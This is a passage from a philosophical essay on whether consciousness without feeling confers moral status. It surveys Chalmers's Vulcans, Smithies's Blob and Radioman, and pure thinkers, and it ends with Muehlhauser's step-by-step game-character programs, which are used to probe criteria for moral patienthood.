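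This explains the hour's drive very well. It is less convincing for the five-to-one choice, because few people would let a human die to save five paintings, though Smithies says it could be permissible to accept some loss of conscious life to preserve things that people value highly enough. To rule out the indirect explanation, Chalmers supposes that the Vulcan's death affects nobody else who has moral status. He still judges that killing the Vulcan would be about as bad as killing a human. Anyone whose judgment changes under this supposition was probably relying on the Vulcan's value to others.

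Smithies also suspects that readers confuse Vulcans with the humans they resemble. He warns that a reader may take away bodily pleasure and pain but leave intellectual pleasure. An injured motorcyclist under a powerful anaesthetic feels no sensations, but he can still be pleased that he survived. This pleasure is also affect, so a Vulcan scientist can't take even quiet satisfaction in a result. It also can't feel the pull of wanting something, because Smithies counts that as a feeling too. Readers who leave any of these feelings in place are judging a being with feelings, which makes it easier to believe that Vulcans have moral status.

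Some people don't share Chalmers's intuition. In *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reports that turning a Vulcan into a zombie seems to make no moral difference, while doing the same to a being with affect does seem to matter. Chalmers would presumably say that the Vulcan loses nearly everything that gives it moral status. Both reactions could come from people who imagine the case correctly, so the trolley problems alone can't decide between them.

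### How much difference a little feeling can make

Chalmers has another argument that doesn't require a direct judgment about Vulcans. He imagines humans whose best and worst experiences are only slightly good or bad. If they matter about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny difference between them and a Vulcan could make such a huge moral difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, this suggests that real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which Chalmers considers obviously false and monstrous.

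Some invented numbers make the options clearer. Give an ordinary person's affect a range of 100, the narrow-range human a range of 1 and the Vulcan a range of 0. An affective sentientist could say:

- Moral status rises in proportion to the range. The narrow-range human then counts for a hundredth of an ordinary person, and a somewhat unemotional person with a range of 50 counts for half.
- Any range above 0 gives full moral status. The narrow-range human is then everyone's equal, and the Vulcan, who differs by 1 point, has no status at all.
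- Moral status rises steeply at first and then levels off, so that a range of 5 is already enough for full status. If every real person is above 5, they all matter equally.

The third option, which Chalmers doesn't discuss, avoids ranking real people and has no sudden jump, but it doesn't remove the difficulty completely. The imaginary human with a range of 1 would count for perhaps a fifth as much as an ordinary person, and a difference of 5 points would still separate beings with no moral status from beings with full moral status. A defender of this option would also have to explain why a range of 5 is enough for full moral status.

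An affective sentientist may do better to defend the second option. The difference between a range of 0 and a range of 1 is small in amount, but it may be a difference in kind, because some things feel good or bad to the narrow-range human and nothing does to the Vulcan. Whether it makes a large moral difference depends on whether affect is the basis of moral status, which is the point in dispute.

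Chalmers's own views are open to a similar argument. He is attracted to the idea that conscious thought gives a being full moral status, while other kinds of consciousness give only partial status. Suppose someone's conscious thoughts became fewer and fainter until only one faint thought remained, and then that disappeared too. The person would lose full moral status because of this tiny last change. If Chalmers replied that having some conscious thought differs in kind from having none, the affective sentientist could say the same about feeling.

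The argument is still a problem for affective sentientists, because the narrow-range human and the Vulcan can have such similar lives. They can do the same research, keep the same promises and make the same plans for next year. An affective sentientist has to say that all of this matters for the human's own sake only because the human has faint feelings, and that none of it matters for the Vulcan's own sake because the Vulcan has no feelings. Someone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to reject affective sentientism. But the position is not contradictory, and the same person may also find it hard to say where else the threshold should be.

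### Whether a Vulcan can want anything

Another response is that Vulcans are impossible because every conscious state involves some affect. Chalmers replies that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem to have little or none, and that standard scientific models allow for neutral states as well as positive and negative ones. Smithies accepts the possibility of Vulcans for a similar reason. Neutral states in humans make Vulcans easier to conceive of, but they don't show that a mind could lack the capacity for affect altogether, because a human in a neutral state still has that capacity.

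A more serious objection is that Vulcans, though conscious, have no desires. Some philosophers, including Smithies and Galen Strawson, think that desiring something involves a tendency to feel pleasure at getting it or at the thought of getting it. On this view, Vulcans cannot have desires. If a being needs desires to have interests, and interests to have moral status, then Vulcans have no moral status.

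Chalmers answers that Vulcans have states that do what desires normally do. They believe that certain goals are worth pursuing, form smaller projects to reach them, and act when they think an action will help. People also do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He accepts that some desires depend on affect, such as wanting fine food for the enjoyment, but he thinks others, like his own desire to advance science, can rest on a judgment that the goal is important. He calls these "Kantian" desires, though he admits that the label probably doesn't match Kant's view. Kant seems to have doubted that rational beings who felt no pleasure or displeasure would be moved by anything they knew.

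Chalmers also appeals to neuroscience. Researchers such as Kent Berridge argue that the brain has different systems for "wanting" (motivation) and "liking" (affect), and that each can occur without the other. If so, a being can be motivated without feeling pleasure.

This supports part of what Chalmers needs. The brains in question have both systems, and one can operate without the other on a particular occasion. This doesn't show that a creature could want things without ever having had the capacity for liking, though Chalmers finds it hard to see what would rule out such a creature in principle. The finding also concerns what can move a creature to act. The brain research doesn't answer the philosophical question of whether getting what it wants is good for the creature.

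### Radioman

A case from the philosopher Warren Quinn raises this question. He imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on a radio whenever he saw that one was off. He didn't want to hear music, news or anything else. The state might explain why he turned on a radio, but Quinn couldn't see how it gave him any reason to do so.

Smithies uses Radioman, as he calls this character, against the idea that motivation is enough for desire. Radioman's behaviour isn't a reflex, since he won't press a button that he believes will cause an explosion. But he gets no pleasure from turning on radios or from imagining it, and a silent radio doesn't bother him. Smithies thinks that he has no real desire to turn them on, and that doing so is in no way good for him. The general argument is roughly this:

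- A being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
- Such attitudes give a being reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it wants.
- So a being that can't feel pleasure has no welfare. Smithies assumes that all and only beings with welfare have moral status, so a Vulcan has none.

The first premise is a version of the resonance constraint, Peter Railton's proposal that nothing can be good for a person unless that person would find it attractive to some degree, at least if rational and aware. The second premise is more controversial, and Radioman is the main example in its favour.

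Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios and has some reason to, though not a very good one. He puts more weight on the fact that Radioman sees no point in what he does, while a Vulcan acts because it judges that science or its family is important. Quinn's own explanation would help Chalmers here, because Quinn thought Radioman lacks something a person needs, the idea that the action leads to something good, and a Vulcan has that idea.

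Smithies replies first that children and animals can act reasonably on their desires without beliefs about what is good, so such beliefs aren't necessary for having reasons. This may be true, but it doesn't show that a Vulcan's beliefs are insufficient. His second reply is that a belief about value can't justify an action if it is itself unjustified, and if it is justified, it only passes on the justification it got from something else. He argues that pleasure can stop this regress because people can feel pleased about a thing for no further reason. Chalmers answers that the same argument would apply to beliefs about mathematics. Those beliefs may ultimately rest on intuitions, or they may support one another, and he sees no reason why beliefs about value couldn't be justified in the same ways.

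Radioman gets no pleasure from turning on radios and doesn't judge it worthwhile, so his case can't show which of these lacks deprives him of a reason to do it. If he enjoyed turning on radios, he would have a reason. He would also have one if he felt nothing but knew that the radios would warn his neighbours of a flood. So affect doesn't seem necessary for having a reason to act.

Smithies could say that the second reason comes from the neighbours' welfare, not Radioman's. That seems right, and it exposes a gap in Chalmers's reply. A Vulcan may have an excellent reason to work on curing a disease, but that reason could lie entirely in what the cure does for the patients, which wouldn't show that the cure is good for the Vulcan. Chalmers can still appeal to Vulcans that have goals for themselves, such as a long career, and say that they lose something if another person ruins those goals.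 Smithies denies even this, since he thinks a being that can't feel pleased or displeased has no welfare to make judgments about, so the two still disagree directly about Vulcans.

### Consciousness that motivates

Luke Roelofs responds to the Vulcan case by changing the criterion for moral status. On Roelofs's view, motivational sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it is capable of conscious states that motivate it. Pleasure and pain qualify, and a conscious judgment that something is worth doing might too, in which case Vulcans would have moral status. Zombies would not, because their motives aren't conscious, and neither would conscious beings that are never motivated to act.

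Roelofs starts from the same resonance constraint as Smithies, that a being's interests must be able to move it, and thinks that only consciousness can motivate action rationally. But Roelofs doesn't say which kinds of consciousness can do this. The view includes Vulcans if judgments without feeling can, but excludes them, as affective sentientism does, if Smithies is right that only feelings of pleasure or displeasure can. Roelofs's view is therefore a middle position only if Chalmers is right about what motivates a Vulcan.

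Motivational sentientism has the advantage of giving a reason to include Vulcans beyond their being conscious. The judgment that Vulcans matter seems to depend a great deal on their projects, and the view explains why projects are relevant. But Shepherd objects that zombies arguably have projects too, so the view also has to explain why the motivation must be conscious. Smithies thinks he can explain this, because on his view reasons come from feelings and zombies have none. Someone who lets unfeeling judgments count needs a different explanation.

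Chalmers considers motivational sentientism much more plausible than affective sentientism, but he worries that it still excludes too much. He is inclined to think that a being with rich conscious thoughts would matter even if it had no motives.

### How close real people come

As far as Chalmers knows, no actual human is a Vulcan. Pain asymbolia and auto-activation deficit each remove part of what a Vulcan lacks, and there are other partial cases:

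- People with congenital insensitivity to pain can't feel physical pain.
- Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is insensitive to pain and also has little or no experience of suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness. Chalmers says that she comes close to meeting half of the definition, but she has plenty of positive experiences.
- Anhedonia, which often accompanies major depression, reduces or removes the ability to feel pleasure. Some researchers think that reduced motivation is the more important part of it.

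These conditions make a Vulcan more plausible by showing that parts of affect can disappear while perception and thought remain, but they don't show that a person could lose all affect and keep their goals. Auto-activation deficit comes closest to removing affect altogether, and patients with it do very little unless someone prompts them. This may be because people need feelings to keep their projects going, or because the condition damages motivation separately. If the damage is separate, the condition isn't evidence about whether a different sort of mind could have goals without feelings.

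A patient who reports no feelings may also still have the capacity for them, which is what matters for affective sentientism. Auto-activation deficit has a most acute period, so some of these patients may feel more at other times. This possibility is why Muehlhauser has to stipulate that Joan will never recover, and why Smithies warns against picturing a depressed person when imagining a Vulcan.

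Cameron's case has some bearing on the narrow-affect argument. She lacks nearly the whole negative half of the range of affect, and it would be absurd to conclude that she matters half as much as other people. This counts against making moral status proportional to the range of affect, but it leaves open whether some affect is necessary, because she has a good deal of it.

Judgments about patients are also hard to apply to Vulcans because other features support a patient's moral status. Joan is human, she had feelings before her illness, and she may have a family who love her. Someone might think that any of these reasons is enough for doctors to owe her the same care as anyone else, and still think that a being that had never felt anything would have no moral status.

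## A being with one experience and a being that only thinks

A Vulcan has plans, knowledge and a complicated mental life, so someone who judges that it matters morally may be responding to any of these. To test whether consciousness alone is enough for moral status, philosophers need a being that is conscious and has as little else as possible. They therefore start with something that has no mind and add one experience.

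Chalmers describes a blob on the ocean floor, an example he credits to Smithies, that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. It doesn't enjoy the brightness, think about it or want it to continue. If the blob has no moral status, then consciousness isn't enough for moral status. David DeGrazia assumes that having interests is necessary and sufficient for moral status. In *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, he asks whether a conscious being has any interests if nothing in its experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

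### A world with one flicker of brightness

Andrew Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, uses a very similar case to ask whether consciousness is good in itself. He imagines two worlds, each containing a single creature. One creature's only experience is of slight brightness, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The other spends its whole existence in dreamless sleep. He asks whether the first world is better.

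Lee recommends repeating the test with a low rumble, a salty taste or a bare sensation of touch before answering, in case the reaction is to brightness rather than consciousness. Lee also recommends checking that the first world seems better and not just preferable. Many people would prefer a world full of light to a dark one, but few would say that light is valuable for its own sake. After taking these precautions, Lee finds it hard to see why the world with consciousness should be better.

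Lee then replaces the brightness with pain. Suppose being conscious is worth 1 unit and a constant mild ache subtracts half a unit. A world whose only creature feels that ache and nothing else would then be better than a world whose only creature feels nothing. Lee finds this hard to believe even when the pain is mild. Someone could avoid the result by assigning consciousness so little value that the faintest pain outweighs it, but Lee thinks the question would then matter much less than people supposed.

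None of this shows that the creature lacks moral status, and Lee says explicitly that he makes no claims about the moral significance of consciousness. Lee (2025) argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being for which things can be good or bad. The two papers are compatible, because consciousness could make it possible for a life to go well or badly without making the life any better. The brightness creature would then be a welfare subject with zero welfare, whereas a stone has no welfare at all.

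### Smithies's Blob and the resonance constraint

Smithies denies that such a creature is a welfare subject, and he argues for this using the Blob, which has more of a mind than Chalmers's description suggests. The Blob is an alien that looks like a blobfish and drifts on the ocean floor. It can't move itself, but it has sensations, perceptions and conscious thoughts. When it sees something red, it may think "That is red", or even "That looks red to me". It can't feel positively or negatively about anything, including its own survival. This makes it a Vulcan by Chalmers's definition, though readers usually imagine a Vulcan as a scientist with a career.

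Smithies asks what could make the Blob's life go better or worse for it. Bringing red objects closer or taking them away neither benefits nor harms it, because it doesn't care about them. He thinks even destroying it wouldn't harm it. People can damage the Blob, as they can damage a plant or a machine, but they can't wrong it.

The obvious reply is that destroying the Blob deprives it of consciousness. Smithies answers that consciousness may be valuable without being good for the being that has it. Similarly, a planet covered in plants may be better than one of bare rock, but it doesn't follow that being alive is good for the plants.

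People do seem to value their own consciousness, though. Charles Siewert, whom Smithies cites, observes that many of us would refuse an operation that removed all our experience and left our behaviour intact. Smithies thinks we would refuse because we'd lose particular experiences we value, such as the pleasure of drinking wine. He imagines that an accident is about to leave him permanently comatose, and he has no preference between experiencing nothing and experiencing only a monotonous tune stuck in his head. This case is useful because it removes the pleasures, but a tune that repeats forever sounds unpleasant, so a reader may be comparing unconsciousness with something bad. Lee's example of slight brightness is more neutral.

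Smithies explains why nothing is good for the Blob by appealing to the resonance constraint, Railton's proposal that a person's good must be something the person could find attractive. Railton thinks that denying this gives "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The constraint allows goods other than pleasure, such as friendship and achievement, since nobody can plausibly have either while being completely indifferent to it.

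The constraint needs a more exact statement, and Smithies considers several:

- Something is good for a being only if it would satisfy one of the being's desires. The difficulty is that a primitive creature with no desires might still feel pleasure, which would be good for it.
- Something is good for a being only if it can motivate the being. This has a similar difficulty, because a creature that is never motivated to act might still be in pain.
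- Something is good for a being only if it fits with desires or similar attitudes that give the being reasons to act. Smithies accepts this version, and infers that a being with no such attitudes isn't a welfare subject.

The Blob has no such attitudes, so on Smithies's view it has no welfare and therefore no moral status. This part of his argument doesn't depend on Radioman or on his claim that reasons come from pleasure, because he stipulates that the Blob is indifferent to everything. So someone could accept what he says about the Blob and still think that a Vulcan with ambitions matters.

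### Chalmers's replies and his fallback view

Chalmers is inclined to reject the constraint. He thinks consciousness can be valuable for a being that has no attitude toward it. He adds that even if the constraint is true, a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive.

The second reply uses Railton's qualification "at least if he were rational and aware". An earlier version of Smithies's paper, *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, raises the question of whether a being must actually desire what is good for it or only be such that it would under ideal conditions. Smithies avoids the question by requiring a welfare subject to have some desires already, and the Blob has none. If hypothetical attitudes are enough, Chalmers can make his reply, but it may count too many things as welfare subjects. A stone that became rational and aware might also find something attractive,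 yet Railton thinks that nothing can be good or bad for stones. Chalmers could answer that the blob already has an experience to find attractive and the stone doesn't. But making the brightness-only blob rational would require giving it most of a mind, and it isn't clear why that mind's preferences should determine what is good for the blob as it is now.

Chalmers is unsure about the blob. He is somewhat inclined to think that a simple capacity to experience light or sound brings partial moral status, perhaps because any experience involves some acquaintance with the world. But he finds this intuition much weaker than the others and accepts that it may be wrong. He also admits that in his book *Reality+* he wavers between saying that all conscious beings have moral status and saying that only conscious beings do.

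If the blob turns out to have no moral status, he would fall back on a narrower view. The capacity for affect would still be enough for moral status, and so would cognitive consciousness (roughly, the experience of thinking) or agentive consciousness (the experience of acting). Experiences of light and sound would not be enough.

This view fits his intuitions, but it doesn't explain why these three kinds of experience count and seeing doesn't. His suggestion about acquaintance can't explain this either, because an experience of brightness also acquaints the blob with something. The suggestion therefore supports the more inclusive view that he would be giving up. Smithies can explain why the blob is excluded, but his explanation also excludes thinkers without feelings.

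### Adding affect, thought and goals

Suppose the brightness-only blob begins to enjoy the brightness a little. Smithies and Chalmers would then agree that it has moral status. The blob can't do anything to prolong its pleasure, but neither of them requires that. Smithies mentions David Lewis's imagined madman, who feels pain without being motivated to relieve it, and says the pain is surely still bad for him. But Chalmers tentatively reserves full moral status for beings that consciously think, so on his view the blob may matter less than a human.

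If the blob thinks but no longer feels enjoyment, it has roughly the mind Smithies gave it. Smithies sees no value for a being in conscious thought or perception as such. Chalmers says that a blob that can consciously think seems to have moral status, perhaps even full moral status. He calls the claim about full status far from clear, because many animals may have conscious thoughts. If they do, he might have to add a further condition for full status or accept that those animals matter as much as humans do.

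The blob could also have thoughts about value. If it judged its own existence good, it would no longer be indifferent in every sense. Smithies would still deny it moral status, because he thinks a value judgment can only pass on reasons that come from somewhere else. He also objects that a theory based on such judgments would leave out conscious beings too simple to make them. But this is a problem only if every conscious being must be included, and Chalmers's fallback view already excludes some.

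Philosophers disagree more about the brightness-only blob if it also has goals, but still no thoughts or feelings. Suppose it steers toward warmer water. If this counts as agency, the blob has welfare on Delon's view and moral status on Kagan's, and on both views its experience of brightness is irrelevant. Mogensen bases moral status without welfare on autonomy, so he would presumably require the blob to be able to reflect on its reasons for seeking warmer water. Smithies would compare the blob to Radioman, who keeps turning on radios for no reason.

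Chalmers's answer is harder to work out. His fallback view requires an experience of acting, and this blob experiences only brightness, so on that view it has no moral status. But he also reports the intuition that desires without affect are enough for moral status in a conscious creature. The blob is conscious, so it should qualify if its tendency to seek warmth is a desire. He could say that it isn't, because the desires he has in mind come from judging that something is important. In that case, the blob's moral status would come from thought, and having a goal without thought would not contribute to it.

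### Thinkers without senses and watchers without motives

Removing the senses from a human thinker is another way to arrive at a thinking being without feelings. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything. It has no bodily sensations or mental images. Avicenna's floating man is similar, except that he has senses and is prevented from using them.

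As far as Chalmers knows, no human has ever been a pure thinker. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention as an example, was deaf and blind but could touch, smell and taste. A human with no working senses from birth would very probably never learn to think. Chalmers nevertheless argues that pure thinkers are possible in principle. We can apparently conceive of a pure thinker that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He thinks that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason it isn't. One such reason would be that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two.

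Chalmers aims there to show that thought doesn't require sensing, and he counts desires as a kind of thought, so a pure thinker could want things. When he discusses moral status, he removes affect and motivation too, leaving a being with rich conscious thoughts about subjects like mathematics and philosophy. He is inclined to say that this being has moral status and that killing it would be a wrong comparable to killing an ordinary human.

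Chalmers considers the objection that such a being must still have some motivation. Judging is a mental act, and a being that spends its time on mathematics arguably wants to think about mathematics. One could suppose that it thinks only because it is disposed to, without any desire to think, but Chalmers isn't sure this is possible. If it isn't, the pure thinker can't show that thought without desire is enough for moral status. The same doubt applies to Smithies's Blob, which also thinks and supposedly cares about nothing.

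Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, a related case, observe the weather and have desires about it but aren't disposed to act on them. Smithies uses them to show that a being may have welfare without being motivated to do anything, since the weather may satisfy or frustrate their desires. Chalmers notes that Strawson also gives them emotions, so he imagines an extreme version that perceives and thinks about the world without affect, action or motivation. He is inclined to grant this version moral status as well. If it loses its thoughts and only perceives, he is no longer confident that it has full status, though it may have partial status.

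### The same features under different descriptions

The beings compare as follows:

| Being | Sensory experience | Conscious thought | Affect | Desire or motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness-only blob | Brightness | None | None | None |
| Smithies's Blob | Limited | Simple | None | None |
| Chalmers's extreme Weather Watcher | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Chalmers's pure thinker | None | Rich | None | None |
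| Strawson's Weather Watcher | Yes | Yes | Some | Desires, but no disposition to act |

Smithies's Blob and the extreme Weather Watcher have almost the same features. The Blob and the pure thinker differ in two ways: the Blob has senses, and the pure thinker has richer thoughts. Having senses can hardly lower the Blob's moral status. So if the pure thinker has a higher moral status, it must be because of the quality or quantity of its thoughts.

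Smithies and Chalmers reach opposite conclusions about these beings because they disagree about whether thought without feeling is enough for moral status, not because of how the beings are described. Each would say that he is judging by the features. Chalmers grants moral status to a thinking being even when it is described as a blob. Smithies's argument denies it even to a pure thinker with impressive proofs, since on his view a being that feels nothing about mathematics has no welfare.

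The descriptions may still affect how strong the intuitions are. Smithies says that granting moral status to every conscious being seems plausible when we imagine humanoid Vulcans and much less plausible when we imagine Blobs. He would say that imagining a Blob corrects a mistake, since it has no human appearance to attract sympathy. But a shapeless thing drifting on the seabed may attract less sympathy than its mind deserves. The name "pure thinker" could have the opposite effect. Chalmers concedes that it may seem to exalt these beings and says that "mere thinkers" would do equally well.

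Chalmers sounds somewhat surer about killing a pure thinker than about the full moral status of a thinking blob. That could be because he imagines the pure thinker doing philosophy, or because the other being is a blob. It would help to separate these explanations if the two exchanged thoughts, so that the blob proved that there are infinitely many primes and the pure thinker only judged, over and over, that one plus one is two. A reader who then ranks the blob higher was responding to the richness of the thoughts, while one who still ranks the pure thinker higher needs another reason. The only other difference in the table is that the blob can see.

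## A game character given one feature at a time

Smithies's Blob thinks, and another version of the blob steers toward warmer water because it has a goal. Readers have to decide for themselves what thinking and having a goal involve. A bottom-up test can avoid this by starting with a computer program, because the programmer can add features one at a time and state exactly what each does. Muehlhauser began such a series with a character from a puzzle game but didn't finish it.

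He also finds programs easier to judge than animals, since nobody yet knows which algorithms an animal's brain uses. He is a functionalist, so he thinks the right program would be conscious. A reader who thinks only living tissue can produce experience will deny that any program in the series is conscious and won't learn much from it.

### A variable called my_pain

Muehlhauser's simplest program is four lines long. It sets a variable called my_pain to 0, then repeatedly adds 1 and prints the new value, beginning with "My current pain level is 1". It continues until somebody stops it or the computer runs out of memory. He doesn't care about this program at all.

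Next he replaces "pain" with "pleasure" throughout. Apart from the words in the printed sentence, the computer turns both programs into the same instructions, because a variable's name is only a label that helps programmers keep track of a number. If the names meant anything to the computer, the first program would be in ever greater agony and the second would feel great pleasure. A third version counts "flibbertygibbets" and runs in the same way.

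He hopes that nobody disagrees about this example. It suggests testing more complicated programs by replacing their suggestive names with nonsense and seeing what is left. In my_pain, only counting is left. The program does nothing with the number except print it, so the number never makes the program avoid anything.

### Watching a program and reading its code

A program's behaviour can be much more misleading than its variable names. In a video by Robin Baumgarten, a program plays a Mario game, making Mario dodge bullets, jump over pits and run for the exit. Mario stomps on some enemies but not the ones with spiky shells, and he seems to choose between many possible routes. A viewer could easily think that Mario is afraid of spikes.

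A method called A* search (pronounced "A star") produces all of this. The program works out where Mario would be if he ran, jumped or waited, and then what he could do from each of those positions. For every unfinished route, it adds the time taken so far to an estimate of the time remaining. It extends the route with the lowest total, then compares the totals again. The program's behaviour has many features that people often take as strong signs of consciousness, but Muehlhauser suspects that anyone who studies the method will agree with him that the program has no experience and no moral status.

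The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg wrote a short book about this gap between behaviour and mechanism, *Vehicles* (1984). He imagined a series of small carts, one of which has a light sensor and a motor on each side. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and more light makes the motor run faster, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the cart swerves right, away from the lamp. If the builder crosses the wires, the cart turns toward the lamp and accelerates until it hits it. Somebody who only watched the carts might call the first timid and the second aggressive, although they differ only in their wiring.

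Braitenberg called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". A builder starts with known parts and sees what they do together. An observer has to work back from the behaviour, which many different mechanisms could have produced. A cart that avoids lamps might have a map of the room or a memory of being burnt, and observers tend to guess a more complicated mechanism than the real one. But knowing how the cart works doesn't settle whether it matters morally. The builder still has to judge whether such a mechanism is enough for moral status, and has no special authority on that question.

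Muehlhauser's main complaint is that most proposed criteria for moral status use words like "goal", "experience" or "self-model", which readers can interpret loosely enough to include the Mario program or strictly enough to exclude most animals. He guesses that the theorists would usually say the programs he describes don't qualify, but their wording often doesn't explain why. Code is precise, so he would like them to point to actual programs that do and don't meet their criteria. He tests theories of consciousness in a similar way, by asking whether a team of engineers who heard the theory would have a good idea of how to build a robot that works that way, and whether anyone would expect the robot to be conscious.

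### The Creeper and the Worm

MESH: Hero is a puzzle game in which the player moves a character, the Hero, across a grid of tiles to an exit. The Hero collects keys, pushes mirrors in front of lasers and avoids enemies, and whenever the Hero takes a step, everything else in the level does too. Muehlhauser wrote code for some extra objects in the game, so he has some idea of how it works. When a bomb goes off beside the Hero, the program checks whether the Hero is carrying a shield. If not, it deletes the Hero and replaces it with an object that looks like the Hero lying under a gravestone. He thinks it is clear that nothing morally bad has happened.

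He begins with two of the enemies. The Creeper moves one tile to its left. If that tile is blocked, it tries straight ahead, then right, then back, and if all four are blocked it stays where it is. The Worm looks up its own position and the Hero's and moves one tile closer. For example, from G5, with the Hero on E3, it tries the diagonal move to F4. If F4 is blocked, it tries G4, then F5, and otherwise stays where it is.

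To describe the difference, Muehlhauser borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can predict it from the laws of physics (the physical stance), from what the thing is for (the design stance), or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires and asking what it would be rational for that agent to do (the intentional stance). The physical stance, or perhaps the design stance, is enough to predict the Creeper. The Worm looks as though it wants to reach the Hero, and we can predict it well by assuming that it does. Muehlhauser judges that neither enemy is a moral patient.

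The code for the two is very similar. Each tries a few tiles in a set order, but the Worm's order depends on where the Hero is. If the Worm has a goal, the goal consists only of that dependence. Kagan thinks even fairly minimal agency is enough for moral status, so he would have to say whether the Worm has enough and, if not, what it lacks.

### A Hero that plans

Muehlhauser then adds features to the Hero. The first version no longer needs a player. The program contains the rules for every object in the game and searches through possible sequences of moves, as a chess computer does, until it finds one that ends at the exit. Alternatively, the program might plan with explicit lists of "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions". Muehlhauser thinks the Hero is still not a moral patient.

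But the Hero might meet a criterion published by Carruthers, who holds that believing a simple desire has been frustrated is enough for harm, even without consciousness. If a wall cuts the Hero off from the exit, the program can't achieve its goal of reaching the exit, and it stores this fact in its list of beliefs. Muehlhauser guesses that Carruthers would deny that the Hero has been harmed, and asks what the program would need to have a real belief that its desire was frustrated.

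Without the label "belief", the game character has only a stored fact that stops its planner from trying a route again. Phenumb's belief that he has failed does much more, since he still wishes for the goal and may ask other people for help. Carruthers could say that a belief that one's desire has been frustrated must have effects like these. A programmer could then try to add them, and Carruthers would have to say whether the new version was enough.

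The Kantian criterion of rational agency raises the same difficulty, since the Hero picks up a key so that it can open a door and reach the exit. Muehlhauser again guesses that Kantians would say the Hero doesn't qualify, and asks what program would. Kantians can at least begin to answer, because Kant's criterion was the capacity to set ends, and the Hero can't set any. A programmer chose the exit for it. The next version could have several possible ends and a rule for ranking them. Kantians who still said it didn't qualify would have to explain how choosing an end differs from applying such a rule.

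*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) quotes the philosopher Georges Rey's 1983 recipe for a thinking machine. The machine needs a formal language to think in, rules for learning from evidence, a decision theory with some basic preferences, sensors, and connections for carrying out the actions it prefers. Rey considered it entirely feasible to program an existing computer this way. He was willing to say that the result would think, but not that it would be conscious.

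### A view, a body and a brain

The second version of the Hero has information only about objects in its direct line of sight. If it can't find a route to the exit, it explores and records the level until it can. Muehlhauser asks whether this version is a moral patient and doesn't answer, but he says the next version "still" isn't one, which suggests his answer here is also no. The change makes it more natural to speak of mental representation, because the program's record of the level can now differ from the level itself.

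In the third version, objects glide across the screen instead of jumping from tile to tile. Each tile is 1,000 pixels wide, and objects move one pixel per millisecond. Every object has a "skin" ten pixels deep and checks every millisecond whether anything overlaps it. If a Worm touches the Hero, the Hero dies at once. This version doesn't seem to meet any new criterion, but it gives the Hero something like a body, which the later versions need.

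The fourth version turns one in every hundred skin pixels into a nociceptor, a sensor for damage. Nociception is the detection and processing of events that damage or might damage the body, while pain is an unpleasant conscious experience. Nociception can occur without pain. Muehlhauser notes that some patients stay awake for wrist surgery and can watch it without feeling anything, although the nociceptors in the hand are responding strongly. He adapted the standard medical definition of nociception to cover machines by dropping the word "neural" and changing "tissue" to "body". By his definition, many personal computers already have nociceptors, because they contain a sensor that detects when the processor is getting dangerously hot and switches on a fan.

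When something touches one of the Hero's nociceptors, a reflex moves the Hero away at twice its normal speed. For example, a touch on the top right sends it down and to the left. Anything that gets deeper than the skin kills it. Muehlhauser still judges that the Hero has no moral status.

He still says no to the fifth version, in which the Hero has a health meter, a variable called SelfHealth that starts at 1,000. Each contact the program detects in the skin removes 1 point, each deeper contact removes 5, and the Hero dies at 0. As he describes it, SelfHealth only determines when the Hero dies. He doesn't say that the Hero plays more cautiously at 50 points than at 950. If the Hero doesn't, the variable would have almost as little effect as my_pain, and its name would be the main reason to call it a self-model. It would be a better candidate if the planner used it to choose safer routes.

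The sixth and last version has a brain, a square of 50 by 50 pixels in the middle of the Hero's head. A nociceptor now sends a signal to the brain at ten pixels per millisecond, so a signal from 400 pixels away takes 40 milliseconds. The brain then triggers the reflex, and information in the signal determines which way the Hero moves. From the outside, the only changes are that the Hero reacts slightly later and that contact with its brain is fatal. So anyone who thinks the Hero gains moral status at this step must think the route of the signal matters. Muehlhauser doesn't think this Hero is conscious.

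He compares the Hero with the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used in 2010 to argue that fish are conscious. They include having nociceptors, sending their signals to a brain for processing, and using mental representations. The Hero seems to meet all three, and also makes plans that avoid its own death. He guesses that Braithwaite wouldn't call the Hero conscious either, and asks what she means by these terms if the Hero doesn't satisfy them.

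Braithwaite can reasonably reply that her criteria are evidence of consciousness, not a definition of it. Footprints in the snow are good evidence that somebody walked past, unless you saw a man make them with a boot on a stick. Fish share ancestors with humans, and in humans these features occur together with conscious pain, so finding them in a fish makes it more likely that the fish feels conscious pain too. A programmer deliberately gave the Hero the same features and added nothing else, so they aren't evidence that the Hero feels pain.

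Carruthers and the Kantians can't reply in this way. They offer their criteria as accounts of what makes a being matter or what harms it, so a program that really meets the criteria qualifies no matter how it came to meet them. They must either show that the Hero doesn't meet the criteria or accept that it matters.

### When the program is too complex to trace

Muehlhauser has continued the series in his head, and he claims that programmers could write and run the later versions. He usually doesn't reach one that seems conscious to him, but he begins to worry in two situations.

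One is when the program becomes too complicated for him to follow. The Hero might run on a large neural network that learned the game from raw pixels over millions of attempts, instead of on rules that somebody wrote. Or its program might come from an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many variants and keeps the ones that play best.

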